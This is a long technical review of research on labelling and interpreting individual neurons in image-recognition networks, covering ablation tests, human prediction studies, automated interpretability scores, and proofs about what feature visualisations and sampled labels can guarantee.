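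In a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Networks with an index of 0.12 were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, removing more than half of a smaller ResNet's selectivity did not reduce its accuracy, and removing about 95% reduced it by about 2 points. Increasing selectivity in the ResNet-18 lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the highest.

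A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations, and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before, so those layers may have kept some class information in a form that the penalty didn't affect.

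The experiments show that a network can do without selective neurons if it learns without them, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, as the youth hostels and waterfalls suggest. Meta AI's conclusion therefore doesn't follow when it argues, in its account of the experiments, that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. Also, the penalty applied to preferences for whole classes, so the experiments don't establish whether networks need neurons for fur or wheels. The results do refute the idea that image classification requires class-selective neurons, and they make it unwise to treat a network's selectivity as a sign of its quality.

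*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) points out that Leavitt and Morcos hardly looked at how the importance of selectivity changes during training. Selective neurons might help a network early on and no longer be needed later.

Selectivity also affects how well networks classify altered images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested the ResNet-18 on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur and noise. Reducing selectivity raised average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 kinds, but made the networks easier to fool with tiny changes calculated to cause mistakes. More selective networks resisted those calculated changes better, but did no better, or did worse, on ordinary corruption. Training on calculated changes also made networks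 more selective. The output of less selective networks changes more in response to small changes in the input, which would help an attacker who can choose the change. Whether selectivity helps therefore depends partly on how the images might be altered.

### What ablation can miss

A neuron can contribute to a model's answers and still seem useless in an ablation test because other neurons serve the same function. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. A simple classifier had picked out five neurons associated with reliable answers. Removing any one of them, or forcing it to extreme values, left accuracy unchanged. Removing all five together lowered accuracy by 2.0 points overall and by 8.3 points on questions about identifying objects, while removing five random neurons had no effect. The test used only 200 questions,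 so the overall drop amounts to four questions. The example illustrates redundancy, but the sample is too small to measure it well.

Training can also change how much damage ablation does. Zhou's team trained an AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's neurons at each step. This spread class information over the whole layer, so removing one neuron harmed the worst-affected class much less than it did without dropout. Fewer neurons in the layer had good labels, and neurons in the layer below became more important to particular classes, apparently to compensate. A small ablation effect may therefore reflect how a network was trained more than what the neuron detects.

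Ablation may also put a network in a state that no photograph would produce. Zero is a natural value for a snow neuron when the photograph shows a beach. But when it shows a ski resort, later layers may never have received a zero from that neuron while others were responding to mountains and white slopes. Some of the damage could then come from this unusual combination rather than from the loss of information about snow. Fixing the neuron at its average activation doesn't solve this, because a snow neuron that is slightly active for every photograph is unnatural too. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that fixing neurons at their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so the size of an ablation effect depends partly on the replacement value.

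Researchers can reduce this problem by copying in activations from another real image. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, did this in a model that fills in hidden parts of radar images. The model has 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise in radar images, even when parts of the image are hidden. Singh and Krishna ran each scene with and without speckle, then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy one. Restoring the speckle neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse, recovering −2.5% of the lost quality, even though their labels suggest restoring them first. Restoring 64 other neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1% on scenes not used to choose them.

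They ran two careful controls. A large change to important neurons might help just because it is large, so they also copied in clean activations from the wrong scene, scaled to the same size. This gave an improvement of −20.2%, compared with 44.4% for the right scene. They also restored the 64 neurons while holding the speckle neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. The model reconstructs images rather than classifying them, so these results are weak evidence of how often labels mislead in classifiers, but they do show that the neurons that respond most to a problem can be the wrong ones to repair.

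### Adding causal effect to the score

Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), scores each of ten neurons in a version of CLIP by averaging four measures. Selectivity is how well the neuron's activation separates images of the labelled concept from others. Causal effect is how far CLIP's output moves when the neuron is switched off, and when its activation is doubled. Robustness is how stable the activation stays when noise, shuffling or calculated changes alter an image but leave it recognisable to people. Human agreement is the share of strongly activating images, including synthesised ones, in which people recognise the concept. The table shows five of the ten neurons.

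| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Trump | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Fashion model | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

All ten neurons have almost perfect selectivity because Bocini chose them for it, but they differ widely on the other measures. The puppy neuron separates clean photographs of puppies from other images just as well as the fire neuron does for fire, but its response is far less stable.

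The average of the four measures is less useful than the separate scores. A neuron with no causal effect and perfect scores on the other three would average 0.75, higher than any of the ten neurons. Leaving causal effect out of the average hardly changes the ranking, and the two versions correlate at about 0.97. Bocini reports that the average of the other three measures predicts human agreement better than selectivity alone, but with ten neurons the correlation was only 0.33 (p = 0.35), which could easily be chance.

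The measure of causal effect also has a more basic problem, which is that it records how far the output moves but not in which direction. A neuron labelled "fire" would score the same if removing it changed CLIP's output about sunsets rather than fire. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that neither a neuron's overall contribution to the output nor its direct effect captures its function. They also traced the effect that passes through later parts of the network, which was significant for each neuron on fewer than 2% of images.

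### Evidence for a causal label

A better test would use the label to make predictions that could fail, as Morcos and Leavitt recommend. For the bed neuron, a researcher would write down in advance which classes the network should recognise less accurately without it, such as bedrooms and youth hostels, and which should not be affected, such as ski resorts. Accuracy on bedroom photographs that don't show the bed should barely change. The researcher would then remove the neuron, test the network on new images, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing other neurons with similar activity. If accuracy didn't fall, the next step would be to remove all the bed neurons together, since the remaining ones may compensate when only one is removed. The result should also hold when the neuron's activation is replaced with an average, or with an activation from another photograph, instead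 of zero.

Adding the activation should have the opposite effect. Copying the bed neuron's activation map from a photograph of a bedroom into the network while it processes a photograph of an empty room should raise the score for "bedroom". An equally large map from a photograph without a bed should raise it less. Passing these tests would justify a longer label, such as "bed, used to recognise bedrooms and youth hostels", but the label would apply only to that network and to images like those in the test.

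## Whether people understand a network better for seeing its neurons

A neuron's label and the pictures it is based on are meant to help people understand the network. Researchers can confirm the label by removing the neuron, but this doesn't show whether the label or the pictures help anyone. If they do, a person who has studied a neuron's pictures should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. Several research groups have tested this with volunteers and paid online workers.

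### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies have adapted. A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that suppress it. They then see two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and pick the one they think activates it more. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants aren't told the neuron's label, so the test measures what they learn from the images alone.

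In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 neurons. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images came from feature visualisation, and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. When they chose correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with feature visualisations, and more often very confident.

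Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the synthesised images did. The photographs have an advantage, since the two images in the middle are also photographs and come from the same extremes. The researchers reply that they aim to explain how neurons behave on natural images. That is fair, but it leaves open whether synthesised images help more with inputs that no photograph collection contains.

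In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, expertise made no significant difference. When participants saw a single activating image instead of nine of each kind, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthesised image. In the first experiment, neurons that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones. This favours the view that labels are discoveries, because critics had suspected that published pictures show unusually readable neurons.

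But how readable a neuron seems can depend on the kind of picture. For one neuron, only four of the ten participants were right with synthesised images, but nine were right with photographs. For another, more participants were right with synthesised images than with photographs.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

This test could not reveal the main advantage that supporters claim for feature visualisation. They say it separates what makes a neuron respond from whatever usually appears alongside it. If they are right, people who have seen a synthesised image should know which part of a photograph makes the neuron respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

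Researchers took photographs that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each with a plain patch. They tried every position for the patch and kept two copies of each photograph, the one that activated the neuron least and the one that activated it most. Participants studied nine reference images, then chose the copy they thought activated the neuron more. Fifty online workers did each version of the task, and the two lead researchers did every version.

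| Reference images | Online workers | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The synthesised images raised the online workers' accuracy from 60% to 67%, about a sixth of the way to a perfect score. They helped no more than photographs did, even though this task should have favoured them. Simple rules that use no reference images did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden and choosing the copy whose patch covered the more uniform region each gave 63% accuracy.

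The researchers themselves did only slightly better, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. The task may explain some of them, because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover an irregular object part, and in some pairs the two activations were close together. People tended to do better when the activations were further apart. Results also varied widely between neurons. People did fairly well on one that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, but on most they scored close to chance or just above it. The average therefore covers some neurons with useful pictures and many without.

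### Why extreme images make an easy test

Suppose a neuron's nine activating images show dogs and its nine suppressing images show empty skies. The two new photographs are then likely to be another dog and another sky. Anyone can match the dog to the dogs without knowing whether the neuron responds to fur, snouts or four-legged animals, so three people with those three different labels in mind would all answer correctly.

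Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the choice harder in tests on two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the extreme reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of each neuron's activation range. At the 99th percentile, people's accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthesised images. With photographs as references, it dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

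This result is the strongest evidence against the view that people understand these neurons. People lost much of their ability to predict a neuron's response even for photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate the neuron more than 99% of photographs do. The neurons that were easiest to predict in the original test also weren't reliably the easiest in the harder tests.

The harder test might seem unfair if a neuron responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes such a split less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations. Even if the split exists, a person who understood the neuron would know about both things it responds to.

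Participants in the original test can also find the answer by elimination. If all the suppressing images show corn, for instance, the right answer is probably the photograph without corn. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the suppressing images had been crucial, since ruling out one photograph settles the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people do with almost no help from the activating images. They replaced those images with photographs from the middle of the neuron's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Guessing would have given a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on neurons from a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on neurons from a vision transformer.

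The same ResNet-50 had scored 83% in the ordinary test, 33 points above guessing, but elimination could account for about 10 of those points. Correcting for elimination also changes which network seems more readable. The transformer had scored only 80%, but that is about 26 points above its own baseline, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

### Are better models easier to read?

evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, sets out Olah's thinking after long discussions with him, though as evhub's own interpretation. Olah's conjecture is that networks become harder to read as they become more capable, and then easier again. One reason to expect this is that a weak network may have to make do with muddled versions of concepts, while a stronger one can form concepts closer to those people use. If the conjecture is right, unreadable neurons could be a temporary problem.

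The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether larger and more accurate image models are easier to understand. It covered nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. More than 1,900 online workers took the two-photograph test on 767 neurons in total.

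With photographs as reference images, all nine models scored around 80%, and most differences were not statistically significant. None was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. With synthesised images, readability seemed to fall as accuracy rose, although a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input scored higher than the ordinary version.

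Nine models are too few to establish a trend, and testing people is expensive. The researchers estimated that testing every neuron in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

The program uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, it calculates Δ(q), the average similarity to the activating reference images minus the average similarity to the suppressing ones. It then estimates the probability of a correct choice:

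p = σ( α [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] )

Here q⁺ is the photograph that activates the neuron and q⁻ is the one that suppresses it. As in Net2Vec's formula, σ gives a number between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the activating images and 0.3 to the suppressing ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number, so p is above one half. The average of p over 20 such choices is the neuron's machine interpretability score.

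The scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human results across the models in the 2023 data, and 0.80 for single neurons, which is about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the program to choose untested neurons, 42 with very high scores and 42 with very low scores in each of two models. New participants found the first group easier than random neurons and the second group harder, which is better evidence than a correlation with old data.

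They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between models seemed to come from a subset of neurons with scores near chance, rather than from lower scores for neurons in general. During training, a ResNet-50's score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images, then slowly fell as its accuracy improved.

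These results cover far more neurons than any human study, but they share the weaknesses of the two-photograph test. The program only compares how images look, without a description of the neuron or any information about the rest of the network. Since it predicts people's scores so well, people may also pass the test mostly by matching images that look alike. The ResNet-50 scored well above chance before any training, so a fairly high score doesn't show that a neuron has learned anything.

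Some evidence does support Olah's conjecture. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as expected if neurons become clearer when a network has more of them. Cammarata also found the last layer of InceptionV1 much more readable after retraining the network with architectural improvements. But across the 835 models, any benefit from better designs was too small to reverse the overall trend.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

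Colin and colleagues designed two tasks for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that don't offer a choice between photographs, so participants couldn't answer by elimination. They tested features from sparse autoencoders, instead of neurons, in six vision transformers. Participants saw a synthesised image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words.

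The score for clicking runs from 0 to 100, and a spot of average activation scores 50. Of the two models trained on labelled categories, the larger scored 86 and the smaller 80.3. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images and serve many purposes. CLIP scored 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. All four are about the same size as the model that scored 86.

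A second program compared each written description with the image regions that most activated the feature, and a third measured how closely different people's descriptions of a feature agreed. On both measures, the foundation models again did worse than the model of the same size trained on categories. Participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than of any other model's, but DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and on agreement between descriptions.

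Colin and colleagues tested only six models, which is too few to tell a moderate decline in readability from no relation between readability and capability. Their conclusion that the two are independent is therefore too strong. They based it on finding no statistically significant correlation, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Their correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, close to the figure of about −0.5 for the 835 models. Correlations with performance at outlining objects were also negative, though a third kind of task showed almost no relation.

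Readability was much more closely related to how concentrated a feature's activity was. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had higher clicking scores (correlation 0.91), and their features were easier to describe. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did much better than DINOv2. This is promising for designers who want capable models that people can read, although the two models also differ in other ways.

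### Comparing neurons with dictionary features

The studies of neurons do not show whether people would do better with other units from the same layer. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this with 481 participants in three experiments. They chose 80 neurons each from ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and matched each neuron with a dictionary feature.

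To find the feature that matched a neuron, they took the 300 photographs that most activated the neuron and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations on those photographs. This gave ten features, and they chose the one that was most often the strongest. One group of participants then did the two-photograph test with neurons, and another did it with the matching features.

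The first experiment used the ordinary test. In the other two, the researchers chose suppressing images from the same categories as the activating images or from related ones, so that participants couldn't answer just by telling, say, fish from dogs.

| Network | Suppressing images | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
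| VGG-16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features than with neurons each time, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. The advantage grew with depth, so it was largest in the late layers, where researchers had the most trouble labelling the neurons of the original InceptionV1. In the experiments with matched categories, people were more accurate on features from later layers, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

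The choice of units also affected the comparison between networks. Participants found the neurons of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 about equally readable, but they did better with ResNet-50's features than with VGG-16's. Part of the apparent difference in readability between models in the larger studies could therefore reflect how well each model's features line up with single neurons.

This test may favour matrix factorisation, just as Klindt and colleagues' similarity score may have favoured K-means. Colin and colleagues addressed part of this concern by estimating how sensitive the network's output was to each neuron and each feature. The output was about as sensitive to the features as to the neurons in ResNet-50, and slightly more sensitive to the features in VGG-16. This makes it less likely that the features are irrelevant to the network, but it doesn't show that the network computes with those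 particular features.

Each dictionary came from 300 photographs selected using one neuron, so the experiments don't show how people would do with features learned from a whole layer's activity on all kinds of images. The researchers also checked the trials and found that matching the categories had only partly stopped people from using category as a shortcut. People were less accurate with neurons than with features on this task, but they were still right about neurons more than three quarters of the time.

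### Finding a planted fault

Engineers usually inspect a network to find out what is wrong with it. It is hard to tell whether an explanation has helped, because in most cases nobody knows the right answer in advance. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this problem by planting the faults themselves.

The faults were trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. A network might classify any photograph with a certain sticker in it as a bus. The researchers planted 12 trojans and synthesised pictures with nine methods, four of them versions of feature visualisation. They showed people the pictures and asked them to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test.

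Three of the four versions of feature visualisation did poorly. Even with the better methods, people identified the right trigger less than half the time on average. They did best when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

This task should suit synthesised images better than the two-photograph test. If no photograph in a collection contains the sticker, the top-activating photographs can't reveal it, but an optimisation program could still draw it. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than real debugging, in which an engineer has no list of possible answers and may not know there is a fault. The low success rates are therefore stronger evidence against relying on synthesised images than their tie with photographs in the covered-patch experiment.

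These results are weaker evidence against neuron labels in general. The participants had only pictures to work from, whereas an engineer who suspected a sticker could add it to new photographs and see whether the network's answers changed, or remove the neurons that respond to it. A planted trigger is also an artificial fault, and people might find it easier or harder to spot a network's reliance on something that occurs naturally, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray.

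### A harder test of understanding

In a better test, participants would study the pictures for a neuron labelled "lamp", for example, and write down what they think does and doesn't activate it before they see any answers. They would then see new photographs one at a time and estimate the neuron's activation on each. With only one photograph on the screen, they couldn't get the answer by elimination.

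As in a test of the label itself, the photographs should cover the neuron's whole range of activations and include near misses, such as a full moon, a white vase or an unlit lamp. Someone who thinks the neuron responds to lamps and someone who thinks it responds to bright round things would give different answers for the moon and the unlit lamp, so the test could show who was right. The clicking task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* can't do this. It uses photographs in which the feature matters to the classification, so participants have to find the active region but never have to decide whether the feature is active.

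The participants would next predict the effects of changing the image and the network. They would say whether the activation falls if someone edits the lampshade out of a photograph and leaves the bulb, and which scenes the network will misclassify more often if someone removes the neuron. People could pass the first part of the test by matching similar-looking images, but that would help much less here.

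The scores would also need to be compared with three baselines. One control group should see no reference images, since people in the covered-patch experiment reached 60% without them. A second group should see pictures for a different neuron from the same layer, presented as if they were for this one. If that group did just as well, people would have learned something from the pictures about the network's photographs or the task, but nothing about the neuron. The third baseline should be the score of an image-similarity program, because a person who understands the neuron ought to do better than a program that only compares how images look.

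## What can be proved about a neuron's label

These tests covered a limited number of neurons and photographs, so the scores can't guarantee how anyone would do with the rest, but a proof can cover cases nobody has tested. Researchers have proved that the images that activate a neuron most guarantee almost nothing about its response to other images. They have also proved that a large random sample of images guarantees how well a label fits, on average, other images from the same source.

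### Pictures unrelated to behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's picture without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test images. Feature visualisation is unreliable by this definition. They altered an InceptionV1 so that the synthesised pictures for its last layer were unrelated to what the neurons respond to in photographs, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 neurons of one layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

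An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on these pictures. Adding top-activating photographs helps, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too. But most networks come from people with no reason to deceive, so for ordinary research it matters more whether the pictures mislead in unaltered networks.

### Following a picture through the layers

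Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for this and ran it on an unaltered InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer, whose correct labels are known because each stands for one ImageNet category. If the synthesised picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cits, it should activate mostly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They picked ten categories at random and made ten pictures for each. At every layer, they compared the activations for a picture with those for a photograph from the same category, using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order their entries. They then rescaled the results so that a score of 1 means the picture is as similar to the photograph as two photographs from the same category are to each other, and 0 means it is only as similar as two photographs from different categories.

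The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographed cats as a photographed pizza was. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The mismatch in the earliest layers isn't worrying, since synthesised pictures have unusual colours and textures. The mismatch in the middle layers is more worrying, because Olah and colleagues describe neurons there as responding to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain. But the scale exaggerates some differences, because in a few layers photographs from the same category were hardly more alike than photographs from different ones. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was below 0.01. The check also covers only ten last-layer neurons in one network, so it is weak evidence against the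 pictures of curve detectors, which lie only a few layers from the input.

Later methods are meant to fix the mismatch. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that starts from a real photograph instead of random noise, and penalises changes to the photograph's activations in one of the network's layers. The resulting pictures passed a version of the check, and were more similar to photographs of their category than those photographs were to each other. But the penalty keeps each picture similar to a photograph inside the network, which is what the check measures, so passing it is weaker evidence than it seems. In a small test of whether people could predict activations, accuracy was 58.4% with these pictures, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation, where guessing gives 50%. *VITAL* (2025) describes a related method that matches the distribution of activations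 inside the network to that of real images. In two user studies, people found its pictures easier to understand.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method but stress that passing it doesn't make a method trustworthy. They advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses about a neuron, rather than to confirm them.

### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

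Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect method, whose pictures pass every check, would not guarantee that we understand a neuron. They treat the neuron as a function f that gives each image x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. They assume that the method finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and reports those activations, f_max and f_min. A person or program then receives this information and may use any rule to predict the neuron's activation on every other image.

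Someone who always predicts the midpoint between f_max and f_min, without looking at any pictures, is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. If the pictures are informative, a rule that uses them should do better.

To see why none does, take two neurons whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1:

A(x) = 0.1x + 1.8 · max(0, x − 0.5)

B(x) = 1.9x − 1.8 · max(0, x − 0.5)

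| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1 |
| B(x) | 0 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1 |

Both neurons have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so a perfect visualisation gives the same result for both. Any rule based only on this result makes the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 their activations are 0.05 and 0.95, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. The result doesn't even determine whether the activation is nearer the highest value or the lowest.

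The general proof works the same way. For any neuron that isn't constant, Geirhos and colleagues construct two functions with the same highest and lowest points as the neuron. Halfway between those points, the two functions differ by the neuron's full range. Any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them, so no prediction has a smaller worst-case error than guessing the middle of the range. Both functions consist of straight pieces, and a large enough neural network can compute any such function exactly, so knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't reduce this error.

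Knowing more about the function can help, but only if that knowledge is very strong. The table lists what someone could then predict from the function's highest and lowest points.

| What someone knows about the function | Its value, exactly or within a chosen error | Whether it is nearer the highest or lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it, trained or not | No | No |
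| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (it only curves upwards) | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness rules out sudden changes. If the activation can't change by more than 1.2 times the change in x, then at x = 0.75 it must be at least 1 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.7, which is nearer the highest value. Neurons A and B both break this limit, since each has a stretch with a slope of 1.9. Tiny alterations to a photograph can change an ordinary image classifier's answer, so these classifiers are also very steep in places.

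Even linear functions are unpredictable once they have two inputs. Suppose one function returns the first input, x₁, and another returns 1 − x₂. Both reach their highest value at (1, 0) and their lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. An image has thousands of inputs, so the two rows that allow full prediction do not apply to real neurons.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with simpler functions or giving up methods that look only for the highest activation. Their evidence that simpler neurons are easier to interpret is weak. Among 84 neurons from earlier experiments, people scored higher on those whose response was closer to linear at the start of the optimisation, with a rank correlation of 0.36. A second measure of linearity had almost no relation to people's scores.

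The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured with synthesised images. For every neuron that a person predicts correctly, there is another possible function with the same pictures on which that person would fail, but training on photographs might rarely produce it. The row for trained networks doesn't show how often it would, because the proof allows any training data, including data invented to produce functions like A and B. Nobody has shown that ordinary training avoids such functions, and a person looking at a picture can't tell in advance whether it is misleading.

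The theorem also assumes that researchers know only a neuron's highest and lowest points. It doesn't apply if they have also read the neuron's weights, as researchers did for the curve detectors, or recorded its activations on a broad sample of images. A few random values of x would be enough to tell neuron A from neuron B.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues prove what such a sample can guarantee. In training, a program searches for a network that matches the categories people gave the images, while in labelling it searches a list of concepts for one that matches the neuron's fixed activations. Both searches can find a match that is good on the sample but poor on other images, so Yan and colleagues can use the mathematics that links a network's error on training images to its error on new ones.

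The simplest score to analyse is accuracy. An image counts as a match if the neuron is active and the labelled thing is present, or if neither is the case. The measured accuracy is the share of matches among n probe images, and the true accuracy is the share among all images from the same source. If the probe images are an independent random sample from that source, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often the two differ by r or more:

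P( |measured − true| ≥ r ) ≤ 2e^(−2nr²)

This holds for one label chosen in advance. A labelling program instead tries a whole list and keeps the winner, which may have won partly by luck. Yan and colleagues deal with this by requiring every label on the list to be within the margin at the same time. If the list has m labels and the total risk of failure must stay below δ, each label may fail with probability δ/m. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/m gives

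r = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose there are 10,000 probe images and 1,000 candidate labels, and we want 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05. Then 2m/δ is 40,000, its natural logarithm is about 10.6, and r = √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 0.023. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 measured accuracies are within 0.023 of their true values. The formula is the same as Yan and colleagues' bound for accuracy. They also show that the winner's true accuracy is at most 2r, or 0.046 here, below that of the best label on the list, because the winner's score may be up to 0.023 too high and the best label's up to 0.023 too low.

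Adding more candidate labels would widen the margin only a little, from 0.014 for a single label chosen in advance to 0.030 for a million candidates. The number of images matters more. With only 100 images, the margin for 1,000 labels would be 0.23.

The bound needs no assumption about the network, which can be a black box, because it concerns an average over many images. Geirhos and colleagues instead asked for a correct prediction on every image.

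### Rare concepts

Accuracy failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of label scores, and the bounds for better scores are much looser. In one simulation, Yan and colleagues use a concept present in 0.1% of images and a neuron that is active on 5% of all images and 90% of those with the concept. The table applies their formulas to this case, again with 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence.

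| Score | True value | Images that count | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.02 | about 500 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.02 | about 500 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.90 | about 10 | 0.73 |

Recall is computed from only the ten images that contain the concept, so its guarantee is useless. The margin for the AUC, which compares images with and without the concept, is also about 0.73. Accuracy is high and has a tight margin, but a label for something that appears in no image would also score 0.95 here. Reducing the margin for IoU to 0.01 would take about a million images.

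These are worst-case margins, and actual errors are usually smaller. When Yan and colleagues simulated neurons and labels with known true scores, the errors shrank at the predicted rate, halving when the number of images quadrupled. Recall and AUC had by far the largest errors for the rare concept, as expected from the formulas.

### Does the same label win again?

Several labels may have almost the same score, so the label chosen can depend on chance even when its score is nearly right. The table shows how often each neuron's most frequent label was chosen in Yan and colleagues' 100 resampling runs, averaged over neurons.

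| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% |
| Vision transformer | 91% | 51% |
| ConvNeXt | 28% | 54% |

Labels usually come from a single run. For the ConvNeXt, two runs of Network Dissection on nearly the same images would often give a neuron different labels. Covering 90% of the runs would take an average of seven labels per neuron, compared with two for the ResNet-50.

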